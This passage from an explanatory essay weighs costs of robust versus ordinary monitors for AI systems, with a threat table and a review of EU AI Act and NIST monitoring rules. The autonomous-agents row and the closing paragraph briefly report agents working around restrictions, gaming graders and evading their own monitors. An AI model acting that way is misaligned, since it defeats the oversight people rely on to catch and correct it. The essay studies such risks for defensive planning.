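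The rule can also underestimate the value of robustness, because π may depend on the design. Thieves who hear that a monitor is easy to beat will come more often, and some will leave if it gets stronger. The company should then compare the total expected losses under each design, using that design's own π. It should also be wary of averages if one loss could bankrupt it, because a bankrupt company can't benefit from the savings in quieter years.

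### When nobody knows the probability

The company can rarely show from its own records that π is below the break-even. If n days pass without an attack, the usual 95% upper limit on the daily probability is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.15% takes 2,000 days without an attack, or five and a half years, and assumes that the company would have noticed every attack. If it would have noticed only half, it needs 11 years, by which time its agents, customers and opponents would all have changed.

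The company can still work with a rough range. Suppose its advisers think π is either 0.01% or 1%. The expected loss rises linearly with π, so only the average value of π matters. If the company gives the higher figure a 10% chance, the average is about 0.11%, and the ordinary design is slightly better. At a 20% chance, the average is about 0.21%, and the robust design is better. The advisers can therefore disagree about π as long as they agree on whether the higher figure has more than about a 14% chance of being right.

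If they can't agree even on that, the company could compare the worst mistakes. Choosing the robust design when π is 0.01% wastes $14,000 a day on average. Choosing the ordinary design when π is 1% costs $85,000 a day more than the robust one would. Someone who wants to limit the largest possible mistake would pick the robust design. But this result depends heavily on the upper figure for π, which anyone can raise by imagining a more formidable opponent. Gilmer and colleagues' demand is useful here because, under it, whoever proposes the figure must describe an opponent who would plausibly attack that often.

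The choice is easier when the company can postpone or divide it. Measures that cost little, such as removing unneeded access, are worthwhile across almost the whole range of attack rates. Where feedback is good, an algorithm like Tsallis-INF can perform well on both adversarial and random data. The company could also use the expensive monitor on only the 5,000 daily sessions that open a customer database. If false alarms are spread evenly across its million daily sessions, this would cut them from 3,000 a day to 15, and the break-even attack rate for protecting those databases would fall to less than one in 350 years.

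### Five questions about the source

It is often easier to describe the source of the harm than to estimate π directly. The table applies five questions to four of the company's problems:

| Question | Misuse for dangerous knowledge | Account abuse | Routine quality decline | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the source see the monitor? | It sees refusals | It sees closed accounts | No | Sometimes, for example when the monitor blocks an action |
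| Does it gain by evading? | Yes | Yes, money | No | Possibly, if training rewarded finishing tasks at any cost |
| How many tries does it get? | Many, across several accounts | Many, but each may cost an account or a card | None aimed at the monitor | Perhaps thousands in one session |
| Is one miss reversible? | No | Usually | Usually | It depends on the action |
| Can the company update the monitor faster than the source adapts? | Only if attackers share their methods | Often | Yes | Rarely within a session |

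A source is likely to act as an adversary if it can see the monitor and gain by evading it. The number of tries it gets affects its chance of success, reversibility affects L, and the speed of updates determines how long a gap stays open. If attackers need a week to find each new gap and the company closes it in a day, they have a working method an eighth of the time. If closing it takes a month, they have a working method about 80% of the time.

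Using a model to obtain dangerous knowledge is the misuse that justifies the most caution, because nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. A robust monitor that would avert a $10 billion loss is worth $15,000 a day even if such an attack would otherwise happen only once in 1,800 years. L should exclude harm from attackers who would switch to another model, but even halving L changes little. The company should still keep the monitor's scope narrow, since most false alarms will fall on biologists and chemists with honest reasons to ask.

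People who abuse accounts also adapt, but their budgets are limited. Suppose each account used to resell free trials costs the company $50. The robust design costs $15,000 a day, so it would have to prevent more than 300 such frauds a day to pay for itself. Fast updates and signals that cost money to fake are likely to be a better investment, as they were for Gmail. The company can therefore plan for a realistic opponent rather than the worst one imaginable.

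A company can rely on samples, baselines and a CUSUM alarm to detect a routine decline in quality, such as an agent getting worse at reading invoices after an update. It can no longer rely on them if somebody starts to gain from the quality score. A supplier whose bonus depends on the score, for example, has a reason to raise it without improving the work.

Neither assumption alone fits autonomous agents well. Their ordinary errors look much like noise, but experiments with o3 and reports of agents working around restrictions show behaviour that depends on graders or safeguards. The company can ask the questions about each type of action instead of settling what its agents are really like. If an agent renames a file in a folder that has a backup, a missed error does little harm and sampling is enough. If it can delete the only copy of a database, the company should require approval beforehand,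 which protects against both scheming and carelessness. If the monitor's verdicts feed back into training, the company should treat the agent as adaptive, whatever its intentions.

### Rules that already use both

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the two assumptions. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Most coding and travel agents probably fall outside this category. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, in the European Commission's official online text, sets duties that apply even without an adversary. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers of systems that keep learning must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

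Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The measures have to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so developers don't have to protect against every conceivable attacker. A developer could defend a choice under that wording with a threat model and a break-even calculation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness, the latter of which covers shifts in the data, including those that a model causes through its own outputs.

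The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include both halves of Article 15, so a provider that tracked only average accuracy would miss part of what it has to check.

Much of the detail is still missing. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. By October 2026, only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had come out, covering quality management, according to the European Parliament's overview *AI Act*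 (2025, last updated that month). Another amendment treats some systems as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy a separate EU law on the security of digital products. That provision doesn't cover errors and feedback loops, so passing a security review doesn't excuse a developer from checking for drift.

In the United States, NIST's non-binding guidance makes a similar division. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe six kinds of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and its difficulties include setting baselines, detecting drift and finding reliable labels. Security monitoring checks whether the system is safe from attacks and misuse. Workshop participants complained that thorough monitoring is expensive and lacks trusted standards.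 Vassilev, lead author on NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning, said in a 2025 presentation that no system can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at once, so organisations have to set priorities for each use.

The European and American texts differ on how to classify AI systems that evade their own monitors. Such a system isn't an unauthorised third party, so on a plain reading it falls under the European paragraph on errors and faults, along with broken sensors. Rao and colleagues put deceptive behaviour under security, and it is the only barrier they list as specific to security.
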